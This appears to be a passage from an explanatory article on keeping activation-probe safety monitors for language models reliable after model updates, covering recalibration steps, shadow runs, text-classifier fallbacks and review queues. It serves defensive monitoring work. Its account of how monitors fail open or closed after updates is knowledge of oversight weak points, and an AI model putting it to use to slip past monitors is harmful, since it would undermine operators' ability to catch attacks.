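*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by changing what the probe reads. Instead of the activation itself, the probe reads its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If an update rotates all activations together, these angles stay the same. After updates, these probes kept their AUROC better than ordinary probes did. When moved to entirely different models, they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, though some transfers failed. The method might let a company retrain its probes less often, but here too, a good AUROC doesn't make the old threshold valid.

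### Before the monitor acts again

Whether a monitor should be allowed to block answers depends on how likely its flags are to be right, and a model update can change that. Suppose 1 in 100 messages is an attack and the monitor has the error rates from the Mistral-7B test. Before the update, 28% of its flags are correct, so blocking is worthwhile if a missed attack is at least 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful block. After the update, only 5% are correct, and a missed attack has to be about 19 times as bad. An operator who hasn't measured the new error rates can't tell whether blocking is still worthwhile.

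After an update, a monitor should therefore go back to shadow running, or the operator should re-measure its operating point, before it blocks anyone again. A sensible order is:

1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new version and count the flags, both overall and for each important topic.
2. If the rate has moved, re-set the threshold and test it on harmless prompts that didn't help to set it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) does this by splitting its harmless prompts in half.
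3. Run labelled attacks through the monitor. If it catches too few, realign or retrain the probe and start again.
4. Run the monitor in shadow on live traffic if the stored prompts can't answer the remaining questions.

Re-measuring may be enough after a small model update if the monitor reads only users' messages. A monitor that reads answers needs more, because stored transcripts contain the old version's answers. The operator can have the new version answer the stored prompts again, but must then check that the labels fit the new answers. In a small comparison by Duan, probes that read responses lost 0.08 AUROC after updates, and probes that read prompts lost 0.03. A shadow run is also advisable when the chat format changes, when the model gains new tools, or when a flag can close an account.

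A company that can't test every probe at once can start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor of these failures on facts known before the update, such as the layer, the monitor's task and the probe's original accuracy. Testing probes in the predicted order revealed failures much faster than testing them in random order. Duan recommends the predictor only for deciding what to test first.

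### Protecting users in the meantime

Moving a monitor back to shadow running removes its protection entirely, which can be worse than leaving it on. Even the monitor that failed open caught 37% of harmful prompts.

The simplest solution is to test the monitor on the new version before switching to it. Running a few thousand stored prompts through the new version takes little time, and a company that trains its own models can do it before release. If a shadow run is necessary, the company can send a small share of traffic to the new version while the old version, with its working monitor, serves everyone else. This isn't possible when the company must withdraw the old version immediately, for example because of a security flaw.

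A text classifier can then take over. Duan notes that such classifiers are easier to reuse across models because they don't read activations. A classifier that reads only the user's message gives it exactly the same score as before the update. If the classifier reads answers, its scores may change, since the new version may write differently. The main drawback is the computing power required. In Anthropic's tests, a cascade of two text classifiers needed about eight times as much compute as the cascade with a probe, which a company may accept for a few days but not for a year.

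A company without a text classifier can send flags to reviewers instead of blocking answers. If the monitor has failed closed, reviewers may receive 15 times as many false flags, so the company needs a rule for handling flags that nobody reviews. If it has failed open, reviewers don't see the attacks it misses. The company can catch some of these by lowering the threshold for the review queue as far as reviewers' time allows. For agents, it can also withhold risky tools or require approval for irreversible actions until the monitor has passed its tests.

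When a missed attack could kill many people and nothing else can stop it, the operator should keep the old threshold in force while measuring the new rates. The monitor may wrongly block harmless users' answers for a few hours, but even if it misses more attacks than before, it will still stop some.
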